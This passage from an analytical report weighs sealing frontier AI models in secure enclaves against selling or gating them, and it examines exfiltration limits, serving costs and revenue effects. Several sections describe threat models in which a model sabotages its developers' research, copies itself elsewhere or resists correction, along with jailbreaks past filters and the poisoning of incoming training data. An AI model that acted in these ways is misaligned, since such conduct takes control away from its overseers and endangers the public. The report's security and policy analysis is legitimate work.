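Exact compression is therefore the best-supported gain, at about tenfold. It requires the two copies of the small model to make identical predictions, and the same rounding differences that complicate checking can garble a compressed message. The gain also doesn't multiply with the 200-fold slowdown from checking. Checking limits what an intruder can hide to a share of the uncompressed text, and compressing the text afterwards does not obviously shrink that share.

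In the worked example, by comparison, removing customers from the enclave cut outgoing traffic a thousandfold with no new technology, which is the strongest technical argument for giving them a different model. A company that kept customers on its most capable model might still get a useful delay by combining checking with compression, but it would rely on a system with many more parts that could fail.

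Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues also sketch a compromise that layers several models. The most capable model would sit behind the tightest limit on outgoing data and answer only yes-or-no questions, while a weaker model outside wrote the replies to customers. Customers would get some benefit from the strongest model without its text leaving the enclave. This makes sense only if the weaker model is also much less dangerous to lose. A limit on outgoing data would not stop a customer from getting a dangerous answer, since such an answer can be very short.

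### What the draft leaves open

The draft standard would let each company set its own limit on outgoing data, according to the size of its model and the threat it expects. Copying out a 2 TB model would take 2,000 days under a limit of 1 GB a day, but only 20 days under a limit of 100 GB a day, and for now a company could call either site an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues also have yet to decide how much shielding the racks need, and whether an enclave should have its own rack, room or building. They ask whether it means much for a company to certify its own site.

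Training a model across several sites may be impossible under these rules. Machines that train a model together normally exchange large updates to its weights repeatedly, which the enclaves cannot do over a network. The drafters mention one speculative alternative, in which each site would train separately for a day and staff would then carry the updates between sites on drives. They don't know whether several layers of encryption could make a long-distance line secure enough against a state. If not, a company might have to find the chips, land and electricity for an entire training run in one place.

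Researchers in the enclave also need outside text and software, and an attacker could plant material in either that corrupts a model during training or manipulates it later. The draft proposes holding all incoming data in a physically separate area until automated checks clear it, with people reviewing what the checks flag. It describes the best available methods as "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries" and calls on companies to pay for research into better ones. An enclave could therefore protect its weights from theft very well and still be open to sabotage.

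Settling some of these questions will require working hardware. The SL5 Task Force plans to prototype security measures for whole clusters of chips and to propose joint research with government agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that another group, Intelligence Security Lab, is developing highly secure clusters. It adds that security teams inside the AI companies also want stronger protection but are trying to get it without slowing development.

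## The case for selling it, the case for gating users instead, and the case against secrecy

Many critics of the sealed enclave agree that frontier models need better protection from thieves, but they object to what the enclave would do to everyone else. OpenAI's leaders argue for selling strong AI as widely as possible. OpenAI and Anthropic both defend gating users, which they combine with filters on dangerous requests. A third group, mostly researchers outside the big companies, worries about what a company might do with a model that nobody else can examine. Most of these people were writing about release or secrecy in general, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to an enclave.

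### Sell it widely

A company that sells its best model can spend the income on the next one. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), who runs OpenAI, describes the company as "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small". Investors have to cover the difference, presumably because they expect large sales later. A developer that kept its best model off the market would have less to spend and lower sales to show investors. After a few generations its sealed model might no longer be the strongest, and the enclave would then be protecting a model that few states wanted to steal.

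Supporters of sealing the most capable model reply that smaller models can bring in plenty of money. In April 2026, as Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from the public, Fortune (2026) put the company's annual revenue run rate at $30 billion. But much of the growth behind that figure came in March, before Anthropic announced the model, so the figure doesn't show what withholding it cost.

The second argument for selling is that other people need the best tools, above all to defend their computers. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) points out that criminals can already do real harm with mid-tier models. OpenAI also expects the abilities of today's best models to spread around the world almost regardless of what American companies do, because techniques leak and open-source alternatives improve. On this view, a company with a lead should use it to help people repair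 their software before attackers catch up. A sealed model could repair only the software its owner chose to bring to it. OpenAI also wants to reach small hospitals, school districts and water utilities through the security firms that serve them.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) calls defence against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He thinks there is only a narrow window for using the best models to secure critical systems, but he also warns against racing ahead at all costs. His argument is mainly about building such models, which a company could do without selling them.

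Scientists could make a similar case, since a company's own staff will not think of every question worth asking. The enclave's supporters could answer that the company can release the results and keep the model. Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. An enclave that tightly limits what leaves it could still easily release a written proof. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) accepts that the company might one day have to work this way, releasing "technologies developed by the AI rather than the AI itself". That would suit a proof or a software patch, but it would be much less useful to an engineer who needs to go back and forth with the model about a particular machine.

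Wide use also reveals faults. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued for releasing steadily stronger models so that people and governments could adapt while the stakes were fairly low. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI explained why it came to see release as a safety measure. It had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in a sudden jump, which was a reason to be very cautious with each early model. It initially held back GPT-2 because of this worry, which Altman now calls misplaced. If progress is gradual instead, a company can learn how to make the next model safe by watching people use the current one, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". An enclave would cut off most of that information about the most capable model, whose faults matter most.

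Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected that the 2025 statement inclined the company towards releasing a model unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of human extinction from AI, went further in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. It argued that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, a company should wait to build it until it knows how to avoid that. This is a poor argument for an enclave, because it counts against training the model at all. Supporters of the seal reply more modestly that a company can learn from how customers use the derivative. But some faults may appear only in the stronger model, and customers would never find those.

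A company that holds back its best model may also lose ground to companies that don't, and a country may lose ground to other countries. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury on the risk to countries: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". But a developer that uses an enclave keeps training and using models, so it hasn't paused. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), mostly at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, even expect competition to push companies away from selling. They argue that the company furthest ahead in automating its own research could extend its lead, and may cut back outside sales to do so.

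Altman's last argument is that people in general should hold power, not "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence". Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that when Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, he accused it of fear-based marketing and complained about people who want to keep AI within a smaller group. He was still warning about control by a few companies in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). Selling access only partly meets this worry, because OpenAI still holds the weights and can change the model or close a customer's account. Altman seems to recognise the problem, because he also wants democratic processes to settle the key decisions about AI.

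The case for wide release allows exceptions. Altman can imagine periods when OpenAI would have to give people less freedom to use AI in order to make society more resilient. OpenAI has said that it may limit some future models to trusted users or constrained environments. The SL5 Task Force is not asking anyone to seal a model today. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how dangerous a model must be before a company holds it back, and neither has set a precise threshold.

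### Filter the requests and vet the users

Supporters of gating think the danger lies in a small share of requests. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it offered the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone could buy Fable 5, but filters sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, along with suspected attempts at distillation, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A small group of approved organisations got Mythos 5, which had some of the filters removed. Anthropic said fewer than 5 per cent of sessions triggered the filters, and some of those requests were harmless. Sealing the model would have made it unavailable in all the other sessions too.

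OpenAI puts more weight on knowing who the user is. A program's owner and an attacker might both ask a model to find flaws in the program, so the request alone doesn't show who is dangerous. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes a tiered scheme for thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of security teams. Users who prove more about themselves get a model that refuses less. Those in the top tier get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI trained specifically for security work.

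In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic differed over how many people should get access, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) notes. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* was giving Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to give defenders a head start. OpenAI doubts that it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wants clear criteria and automated identity checks to determine most access. Its objection to central decisions applies even more strongly to an enclave that admits a dozen people or nobody.

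A company can also adjust a gate after launch. If misuse rises, OpenAI can block more requests, reduce a customer's quota, ask for identification again or end access. To do this well, a company has to see what customers are doing, which reduces their privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. OpenAI may restrict access to its more permissive models for customers who want it to keep no records.

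Neither company regards its filters as perfect. Anthropic thinks nobody can completely prevent universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing any blocked request so that it gets past a model's safeguards. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one in Fable 5 before the launch and found none, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic aims to make jailbreaks so slow and expensive that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. OpenAI accepts that safeguards on users are not enough, and also wants stronger protection for the weights and closer control of insiders.

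Given those admissions, the enclave's supporters can reply that a thief who copied the weights from Fable's servers would have the restricted Mythos 5 too. METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities, observes in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that withdrawing a model from sale ends the risk of customers misusing it. The risk of theft remains for as long as the company has the weights and guards them poorly.

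A supporter of gating could answer that the company should guard its commercial servers better, perhaps with the limits and checks on outgoing data that Rinberg and colleagues have tested. Whether that would be enough depends on the attacker. Someone who fears that a customer will build a biological weapon this year has good reason to spend money on filters first, but filters would not stop China from taking the weights, if that is the threat the company expects.

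### Who would check a sealed model?

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills in November 2026 that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as staff at the leading companies debated whether to stop releasing their strongest models. METR had set out the reasons almost two years earlier. A thief can steal a model before its release, and employees can misuse it. The model might also pursue goals its developers did not intend, for instance by sabotaging their research or trying to copy itself elsewhere. An enclave is designed to prevent theft and escape, but it does little to stop the people in charge from misusing the model.

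Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a product on sale attracts user reports, independent research and press coverage, and that companies often fix problems once they become visible. A model used only inside the company gets none of this scrutiny. It may also have fewer safeguards than the public version and more access to the company's systems, including permission to change code or start training runs. If it helps to design the next public model, decisions that no outsider saw will affect what everyone else uses. Kwon and Casper contrast this lack of scrutiny with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site.

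Daniel Kokotajlo makes a fuller case against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, which he founded. By AGI he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects the first company to train one to hide it for months while using it to build better systems. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

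He thinks this group would probably get it wrong. Some faults make an AI try to stop people from noticing or correcting them, and he expects rushed, largely automated research to produce at least a few of these. Once the AI has wide permissions, one such fault could be catastrophic. He thinks the most likely outcome is a superhuman AI with the wrong goals and a small group of insiders who believe it has the right ones. If the AI did obey the insiders, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else, and even well-meaning people might be tempted to abuse it.

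Kokotajlo also doubts that secrecy would keep rivals from learning what a leading American company has built. He expects the Chinese government to find out whether or not the American public does. The Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought it would make rivals race harder, but he now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway.

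The comparison weakens the case for an enclave less than the case for secrecy in general, because an enclave can protect the weights even if everyone knows they exist. Kokotajlo also wants to keep the weights away from terrorists. He would have companies publish their best internal test scores and a safety case, which is a written argument for why the model does not endanger the public. Companies would let employees criticise the safety case openly and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use.

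That last demand is hard to meet with a tight limit on outgoing data. If 10,000 researchers shared the 1 GB a day allowed in the earlier example, each could receive 100 kilobytes a day, or roughly 17,000 words of plain text. This is plenty for someone reading the answers, but not for someone running thousands of automated tests, and it would leave nothing for the company's own staff. Under the draft SL5 standard, the researchers would have to travel to the site, or the company would have to accept a weaker seal.

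Stix and colleagues propose a compromise. Before using a model internally, a company would describe its abilities, test results and safeguards to cleared employees and the relevant government agencies. Two new bodies inside the company would oversee how staff used it. The government might offer energy and better security in return, which would fit well with Nevo's plan for jointly run sites. Kokotajlo's argument suggests this would not satisfy him. He fears that a president who knew the secret would see a whistleblower as a traitor, and that officials would consult few outside experts because any of them might leak.

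Supporters of the seal can fairly reply that sealing a model does not require hiding what it can do. A company could publish test scores without releasing the model's weights, and a model kept at only a few sites would be easier to inspect. METR itself wants stronger security for weights and acknowledges that openness sometimes raises the risk of theft, since a thief who doesn't know a model exists is less likely to try to steal it. It suggests treating dangerous abilities the way security researchers treat newly discovered software flaws, which they disclose responsibly but don't always announce right away.

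Even without an enclave, the public hears about new models after a delay. In 2025 Kokotajlo guessed that a new ability was typically announced three to nine months after it first appeared. Outsiders can use a model once it is released, but they might never get to use one that is permanently sealed. The case for the enclave is therefore much stronger if someone independent can examine what is inside, but the SL5 draft is mainly about keeping people out.

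### Where the positions part

Evidence could at least partly settle the disagreement on six points. Few people in this debate have addressed all six, so some entries in the table extend a position to a question its holders have not discussed.

| Disputed point | Seal the model | Sell it widely | Gate it | Demand accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of serving | The strongest model will cost so much to run that most customers will choose a smaller one anyway. | Costs will fall fast enough for a mass market to use the strongest model. | Filters and identity checks will add little to the cost of serving it. | High costs will keep some models internal even without a seal. |
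| Lost sales | The research done inside will be worth more than the lost sales. | The loss will leave less money for the next model. | Filters will lose few sales, because they affect few sessions. | Companies may accept the loss to gain a lead, so it will not prevent secrecy. |
| Research inside the seal | Staff and AI systems will work well enough there to keep the company ahead. | The company will miss faults and ideas that outside users would have found. | Security rules will slow research more than they need to. | Research may move too fast for a few insiders to check. |
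| Distillation | The derivative will give away much less than the stolen weights would. | Abilities will spread anyway, so the seal will buy little time. | Filters will catch or slow most large attempts. | Rivals will keep up through copying or spying while the public stays uninformed. |
| Outside access | A few approved users, or none, will be enough. | A few partners cannot protect everybody else. | Companies can vet users by the thousand. | Finding the faults will take thousands of independent researchers. |
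| Visibility | Cleared inspectors can monitor a few guarded sites. | People will learn what AI can do by using it. | The developer's records will reveal most serious misuse. | The public will know less and less unless companies have to disclose more. |

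## How the cost of serving already pushes developers toward smaller models

Smaller models cost less to run because they can answer more questions with the same chips, so developers have a reason to steer customers toward them even without security concerns. So far, cost alone has not pushed the largest models off public servers. If it did, sealing them in an enclave would take little away from customers.

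### Why a larger model costs more to run

The numbers in a model's weights are also called parameters. To process one token, the chips do roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter in use, so a model with N active parameters needs about 2N operations per token. This estimate leaves out some work, such as the extra calculation for very long documents, but it is good enough for comparing models. A model with ten times the active parameters needs about ten times the arithmetic for an answer of the same length.

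Many large models are divided into blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so the parameters active for any one token can be a small part of the total. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, an article in an AI newsletter, gives rough outside estimates for GPT-4 of more than a trillion parameters in total and about 200 billion active. It also reports rumours that later models such as GPT-4o had as few as 60 billion active, which would cut the arithmetic per token by 70 per cent compared with GPT-4. All of these figures are guesses with wide margins of error.

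The chips also have to hold the weights in memory and read them, including the experts that a particular token skips. At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 1 TB. Suppose all of them are active, and a group of chips can read 50 TB a second. The group can read all the weights 50 times a second, so it can generate about 50 tokens a second for a single customer. With a hundred customers at once, each pass produces a token for every customer, for a total of 5,000 a second. With two customers, the same chips produce 100. A large model is therefore especially wasteful when few people use it, because the company has to pay for enough chips to hold the whole model however few customers it serves.

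Better hardware is easing the memory problem. *Our latest work*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure includes the effects of memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic.

### Training a large model to teach a small one

Answering questions can eventually cost more than training. Training takes about 6N operations per token, three times as many as answering, because it also involves calculating how to adjust each weight. The table compares two invented models, one with a trillion active parameters and one a tenth the size. Both train on 20 trillion tokens and then process a quadrillion (10¹⁵) tokens for customers.

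| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters (N) | 10¹² | 10¹¹ |
| Training: 6N × 2×10¹³ tokens | 1.2×10²⁶ operations | 1.2×10²⁵ operations |
| Serving: 2N × 10¹⁵ tokens | 2×10²⁷ operations | 2×10²⁶ operations |

Serving a quadrillion tokens with the large model takes almost 17 times as much computing as training it did. Serving them with the small model instead saves 1.8×10²⁷ operations, enough to train the large model 15 times. A service handling a trillion tokens a day, the figure Rinberg used for OpenRouter, would reach a quadrillion in under three years.

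A company could therefore train the large model mainly to teach the small one. Suppose the large model generates a trillion tokens of training data for the small one, which takes another 2×10²⁴ operations. Training both models, generating the data and serving only the small model would take about 3.3×10²⁶ operations. Training and serving only the large model would take more than six times as many. Once the large model exists, serving the small one instead saves enough operations to offset those used to generate its data and train it after about eight trillion tokens, or eight days at OpenRouter's rate.

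The calculation holds only if customers accept the small model and it doesn't need many more tokens to do the same job. A small model that wrote ten times as much before reaching an answer would save nothing. Training only the small model is cheaper still, so a company needs a reason to train the large one. Either learning from the large model must make the small one noticeably better, or the company must want the large one for something else, such as its own research.

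### GPT-4.5 and Behemoth

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is the clearest case of a company withdrawing a large model because of its cost. OpenAI released it as a preview on February 27, 2025, at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. In its note to developers, OpenAI called the model "very large and compute-intensive". It was already considering whether to keep selling the model through the API, the service that lets other companies' software query a model, because it had to balance serving current models against building future ones.

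On April 14, OpenAI announced GPT-4.1 at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, and gave developers three months to switch from GPT-4.5. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, confirms that GPT-4.5 left the API on July 14, four and a half months after its release. By OpenAI's figures for typical use, GPT-4.5 had cost customers about 37 times as much per token as GPT-4.1.

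The replacement was also better at much of the work developers wanted. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports that GPT-4.1 solved 54.6 per cent of the problems in a software engineering test, compared with 38 per cent for GPT-4.5. The larger GPT-4.5 scored higher on some other tests, including OpenAI's hard test of following instructions (54 per cent against 49). OpenAI said it would carry GPT-4.5's creativity, humour and writing quality into later models, but did not explain how.

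GPT-4.5 may have been OpenAI's largest model on sale, but it was not its strongest at everything. It scored 36.7 per cent on a competition mathematics exam, while o1, an older OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, scored 74.3. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, noted that it also scored below the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 on a coding test. OpenAI had little reason to keep paying to serve a larger model without a clear advantage. An enclave would take a model that does have a clear advantage off the market, and customers would presumably be less willing to give it up.

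The news site Techzine reported that OpenAI would keep GPT-4.5 available to paying ChatGPT users after developers lost access, so a thief would still have had a running copy to try to steal.

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth comes closer to being a model used only to train smaller ones. In April 2025 Meta released two smaller models, Scout and Maverick, each with 17 billion active parameters, and said it had used Behemoth to train them. Behemoth had 288 billion active parameters and was still in training itself. It needed about 17 times as much arithmetic per token as either smaller model. Meta set no price for Behemoth and did not release it that year.

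Cost was probably not the only reason Meta didn't release Behemoth. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had delayed the model because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Meta also normally published its Llama weights for others to download and run, so it would not have borne the full cost of serving Behemoth. The case shows that a company can get some use from a large model without offering it to the public, but Meta might well have released a stronger Behemoth.

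### Too few chips for Claude Fable 5

Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, had the clear advantage that GPT-4.5 lacked. Anthropic described it as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available. The company expected demand to be very high and hard to predict, and it didn't have enough computing capacity to give every subscriber the model indefinitely.

Anthropic dealt with the shortage by changing how people paid. Subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost until June 22. From June 23 they would need usage credits, though Anthropic aimed to return the model to ordinary subscriptions once it had the capacity. Customers who paid by the token, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, got full access from the first day.

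A subscription makes a shortage worse because the customer pays nothing extra for each question. Charging by the token discourages less valuable questions and brings in money for the rest, so Anthropic could ration Fable 5 without withdrawing it. Anthropic also offered the model through other companies' platforms, which is very different from keeping it at a few guarded sites.

Fable 5 cost less than half as much as April's Mythos Preview. Anthropic expected users to find Mythos 5, the less filtered version of Fable 5, at least comparable to Mythos Preview in most cases. So within about two months, roughly that level of ability had become cheap enough to sell widely. However, Anthropic says it held Mythos Preview back while waiting for better safeguards, and doesn't give price as its reason.

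More chips should relieve shortages like this, though demand may grow just as fast. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### How quickly small models catch up

The cost of getting an answer of a given quality has been falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) worked out the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games at different dates. They found that it fell by an average of 47 per cent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents.

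The cost of matching a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches that level, at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance, until competitors and better technology bring the price down.

The 13-fold figure is an average over a few tests, and the pace varies a lot between them. Roodman and Bye found that costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of maths problems but only 3.2-fold on another. All these figures measure what customers pay. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, asked how much of the fall came from investors covering the companies' losses, which can't be determined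 from these figures. OpenAI attributes its September price cuts to more efficient ways of running models and reusing earlier calculations, according to Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*.

Within a month of releasing its most powerful model, a developer can have a cheaper one that performs about as well. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most powerful model on sale, in early September 2026. By September 29 it had a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, that came within a point of Astra on a broad index of AI tests. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) puts the average cost per task in the index at $0.72 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $3.26 for Astra.

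On November 17, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15 per cent of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Its price per token was 20 per cent of Astra's, so some of the saving must have come from elsewhere, such as shorter answers. The two models are not interchangeable, though. On a separate index of coding tasks, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol, mainly because it left out key facts more often when answering questions about code.

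This helps a company that wants to sell derivatives, but it complicates the security case for sealing the original. If OpenAI had sealed GPT-6 Astra in September, by November it could have been selling a model about as good from ordinary commercial servers. A state that stole the cheaper model would have gained roughly the ability the enclave was built to protect. The stolen model would probably also have needed fewer chips to run, which matters to a country facing a shortage because of export controls. The seal would be worth keeping only if the company kept replacing the model inside with a better one, or if the older model could still do something important that the index doesn't measure.

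### Does cost take the largest model off the public servers?

So far it hasn't. The companies don't publish the sizes of their current models, so price is the best available sign of what each costs to run, although it also includes the company's profit. The table gives launch prices for the models discussed here.

| Model | Launched | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
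| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $75 | $150 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | $2 | $8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | $2 | $10 |

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on the same day and offered both to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers and to developers using the API (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI recommends Astra for "your hardest projects" and Sol for everyday work. Anthropic also has a range of models, from Haiku 5.5 up to Fable 5.2, which led the Artificial Analysis index in November.

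Prices like these give customers a strong reason to send routine work to the smaller models. Summarising a million tokens of documents with Luna costs a hundredth of what it would have cost with GPT-6 Astra. Very large projections of AI use also tend to assume cheap models, including Stewart's (2026) upper estimate, in *The Epoch Brief*, of nearly two billion AI agents. These figures don't show how traffic is divided, but it would be surprising if most of it went to the most expensive model.

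The same improvements make the top model cheaper to sell. GPT-6.2 Astra launched at a price per token 20 per cent lower than GPT-6 Astra's, and OpenAI says it did better on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. GPT-4.5 cost 37 times as much as GPT-4.1 for input, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol. A customer can easily justify paying four times as much if the better model saves an engineer an hour on a hard problem. When leading companies debated keeping their strongest models in-house in November 2026, the employees Mills described were worried about safety, not the cost of serving customers.

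A company might still withdraw a large model if it ran short of chips. Chips used to serve customers can't be used for research, and OpenAI's remarks about GPT-4.5 show that the company weighs these uses against each other. But a company that already runs a large model for its own staff has paid to load it into memory, so it can sell spare capacity at little extra cost. This gives it a financial reason to keep selling the model when its chips aren't fully used.

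Moving most traffic to smaller models could make the strongest model's weights easier to protect, though it doesn't protect them by itself, since a thief needs only one copy. Suppose customers of a 2 TB model need 1 TB of answers a day, and high prices send 99 per cent of that traffic to a smaller model. The company could then put the large model at a separate site and limit the data leaving that site to 10 GB a day. Copying out the weights would take 200 days instead of two. The company would have to stop serving the model from many data centres and through other companies' platforms, but it could still sell access to the customers who needed the model most.

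## What customers pay for the strongest model, and what withholding it would cost

A developer that seals its strongest model gives up what customers would have paid for it, less whatever they spend on its smaller models instead. The best evidence on the size of that loss comes from Anthropic, because it had to withdraw its top model for 18 days in June 2026 and published its accounts that autumn before selling shares to the public. In a large sample of American businesses, only about a tenth of spending with Anthropic that summer went to its most expensive model. The greater risk is that customers who can't get the strongest model will take all their business to a rival that sells a better model than the developer's smaller ones.

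### Prices at the top

Anthropic charged its approved partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. Fable 5 costs twice as much as Opus 4.8, the next Claude model down, according to Dataconomy (2026). The table compares these launch prices with those of OpenAI's two main models from November.

| Model | Who can buy it | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
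|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Approved partners, from April 2026 | $25 | $125 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anyone, from June 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anyone | $5 | $25 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Anyone, from November 2026 | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Anyone, from November 2026 | $2 | $10 |

A customer who moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 and used the same number of tokens would spend half as much. Moving from Astra to Sol would cut the bill by three quarters. A developer that withheld its top model would lose that revenue even if every customer switched to its smaller model.

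Mythos Preview's high price is weak evidence of what people will pay. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits to the partners, enough for 800 billion output tokens at the list price, so many of them may have paid little or nothing.

A lower token price also doesn't always make a model cheaper for a particular job, since a better model may need fewer tokens or fewer attempts. Anthropic told investors that Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5, as quoted in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). On some jobs the price hardly matters. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 took a day to finish a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Even if the model had written 100 million tokens, the output would have cost $5,000.

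### How much of the money goes to the top model

Ramp, an American company that handles card payments and bills for businesses, tracks AI spending by more than 70,000 of its customers, which tend to be smaller firms. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Ramp's breakdown for July 2026. Opus 4.8 accounted for 28 per cent of spending and Fable 5 for 8 per cent, slightly less than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6.

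Willison describes these as shares of spending on Anthropic's models, but the ten models listed add up to only 63 per cent. They may instead be shares of spending on all companies' models, in which case Fable 5 accounted for about 13 per cent of spending on Anthropic's. 赵's *AI商业模式遭冲击？*, a Chinese account of the Financial Times' reporting on Ramp's data, puts Fable's share of Anthropic's sales at about 11 per cent two months after launch, with little sign of growth.

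Analysts and investors quoted there mostly blame the price and say older models are good enough for most business work. Fable 5 also had an unusually bad start. The government forced it off the market in June, its price changed several times in July, and some customers disliked Anthropic's 30-day data retention. A top model without those problems might have sold better.

Businesses spent about three quarters as much on Fable 5 that month as on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was then OpenAI's best model and cheaper than Fable, according to *7月美国AI消费* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If Fable's 8 per cent was a share of all AI spending, Sol took nearly 11 per cent. Anthropic's models took at least 63 per cent, leaving at most 37 per cent for OpenAI and everyone else, so Sol made up at least 29 per cent of what these businesses spent with OpenAI. This is a long chain of inference from one list, but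 it shows how much the cost of withholding a top model could vary between companies. A top model that customers find affordable may cost several times as much to withhold as one they mostly avoid.

Most of the money goes to models at or near the top, although the single most expensive one gets a modest share. In October, the Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra models together accounted for 69.5 per cent of spending, up from 67.7 per cent in September, according to Ramp's economist, Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports that Anthropic earned more than any competitor in July even though its tokens cost more.

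Kharazian's figures also roughly show how buyers respond to price. The average price of a million tokens fell 21 per cent in a month while total spending rose 1.65 per cent, which implies customers used about 29 per cent more tokens. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, and the average price also falls when customers switch to cheaper models. Still, customers who had to move to a half-price model would probably buy more tokens, so the developer would lose less than half of their spending.

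#### Who the buyers are

Kharazian finds that 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. The median firm in that group spends $10,200 per employee per month, compared with $16.32 for the median firm overall. Engineering teams account for 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department.

These heavy users would probably lose the most if a developer sealed its best model. Anthropic says Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex, and such tasks are common in software engineering. Cheap, fast models are better suited to customer service, whose share of spending rose from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent in October. If that kind of work keeps growing, withholding the best model could cost a developer a smaller share of its total sales.

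#### How fast they move

Customers take up a new model within days if the price suits them. Anthropic released Opus 5 on July 24, and it took 3.5 per cent of July spending. Because it was on sale for only eight days that month, its share over those days was about 14 per cent, well above Fable's 8 per cent. Opus 5 had overtaken Fable by late August.

Customers also leave old models quickly. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. If a developer kept its best model sealed, a freshly distilled model could fill the same role as Opus 5, which was new, cheaper than Fable and popular. Last year's best model would be much harder to sell. Withholding each new model for its first six months before releasing it would also save less revenue than it might seem, because a model earns most of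 its money while it is new.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

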